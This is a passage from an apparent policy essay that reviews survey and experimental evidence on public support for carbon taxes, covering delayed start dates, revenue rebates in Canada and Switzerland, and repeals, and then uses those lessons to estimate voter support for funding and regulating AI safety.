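Most of Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout's respondents preferred a plan like the first to one like the second. Simple impatience can't explain their choice, because an impatient person who cared only about the cost would like the first plan least. They may have wanted predictable bills, or feared what a rising tax would eventually cost. The third plan is much cheaper than the others, so its popularity in the American study isn't surprising. Most of the saving disappears when the later tax makes up for the delay, as in the fourth plan.

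The studies therefore conflict only if people like delay for its own sake, and the evidence for that is modest. Silvi and Padilla Rosa measured impatience by asking people to choose between $500 now and more money in a year. They conclude that impatience fully explains the preference for a three-year delay, because the effect of the 2024 start date was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for impatience. But the effect had already lost significance when they controlled only for party, income and similar characteristics. Their better evidence is that impatient people seemed to object less to a tax that began in 2027, though this result was only marginally significant.

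Neither study tests how people react to a delayed benefit, since both varied when people would pay. Silvi and Padilla Rosa came closer when they described the tax's effect on emissions by either 2030 or 2050. Support was slightly higher for the later date (65% compared with 61%), probably because it came with a more ambitious goal, but the difference wasn't significant after they allowed for the tax's other features. Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, in *Discounting or Ideology?*, told 801 Americans that the country had to act on climate change either immediately, within a year or within ten years, and found that the deadline made no overall difference. These are weak tests, because neither offered the same benefit on different dates, but they give no sign that a distant date deters many people.

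Payments scheduled for later also depend on a future government to collect them. Silvi and Padilla Rosa point out that people who vote for a tax that starts in 2027 may change their minds when 2027 arrives. France had scheduled yearly increases in its carbon tax when the yellow vest protests began in November 2018, and the government cancelled the next one within weeks. Both Washington measures would have relied on similar increases for decades.

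### Giving the money back

In the same American experiment, returning the revenue to citizens increased support considerably. On average, 67% voted for the tax when its revenue went to citizens, compared with 59% when it went into the federal budget. At the highest tax rate, the figures were 64% and 49%. Respondents who would get a payment also cared less about when the tax began.

Payments seem to help partly because they require less trust. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of trust in political institutions raised support by about 4 points when the government kept the money, and by about 2.3 points when it sent the money to citizens. The experiment wasn't designed to test this difference, but the result fits the evidence from Social Security and petrol taxes that people worry about what politicians will do with the money.

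Actual carbon tax rebates have raised public support less than their advocates hoped. *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) covers Canada and Switzerland, the two countries that paid them. Many people in both countries didn't know about the rebate, and those who did generally underestimated it. Swiss residents receive theirs as a discount on their health insurance bill, where it is easy to miss.

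Telling people the correct rebate amount raised support modestly in Switzerland and may have lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's beliefs about the rebate depended more on their party than on their finances.

The design of the experiment probably explains much of the contrast. Silvi and Padilla Rosa's respondents saw the cost and the payment side by side, calculated for their own income, and had no reason to doubt the figures. A Canadian driver saw the price every time she filled her car and the rebate four times a year, while politicians argued about whether she was gaining or losing. Douenne and Fabre (2022) found that most French people were also too pessimistic about a carbon tax with a rebate, expecting to lose more money than they would have.

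In 2025, Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer carbon charge, although official estimates suggested that most households got back more in rebates than they paid in fuel charges. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax on the same day. That tax had been in place since 2008 and was Bauman's model for the 2016 measure in Washington. In 2018, Fortune still described British Columbia's tax as popular despite the higher prices. Neither rebates nor long experience with a carbon tax guarantees that it will survive.

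### A price that voters can't see

Jones's modest budget for AI safety would cost about $300 per American each year, slightly more than the $266 that Washington voters rejected. If Congress raised the money through a visible tax, the carbon votes suggest the tax would struggle to win support. But most of the cost of AI safety is hidden in company budgets and slower products, which probably makes safety rules easier to support than a carbon tax.

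But opponents could make that cost more visible. Washington's "fee" fell on large emitters, as a chip tax would fall on AI companies, yet opponents still campaigned on household bills. An AI company could similarly tell voters that safety rules would make its products more expensive or delay a new medicine.

The Washington campaigns suggest roughly how much support AI safety measures might lose. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 59% supported government testing of AI models after reading arguments on both sides. A 20-point loss would reduce that to 39%. The same loss would reduce the share who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation from 78% to 58%, still a majority. The loss might be much smaller because AI safety measures would not raise fuel prices, but no state has yet held a campaign that would test this.

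Americans also have a better reason to act alone on AI than Washingtonians had on climate change. Washington State produces about 0.2% of the world's emissions, whereas many of the leading AI developers are American, so national rules would cover a large part of the danger. Voters may still doubt that these rules would help if China kept developing AI.

Rebates are less useful for AI safety than for carbon pricing. A carbon tax cuts emissions by making fuel more expensive, so it still works if the government gives all the money back. A tax that pays for safety research works only if the government keeps the money and spends it well, and many voters don't believe it will spend it well.
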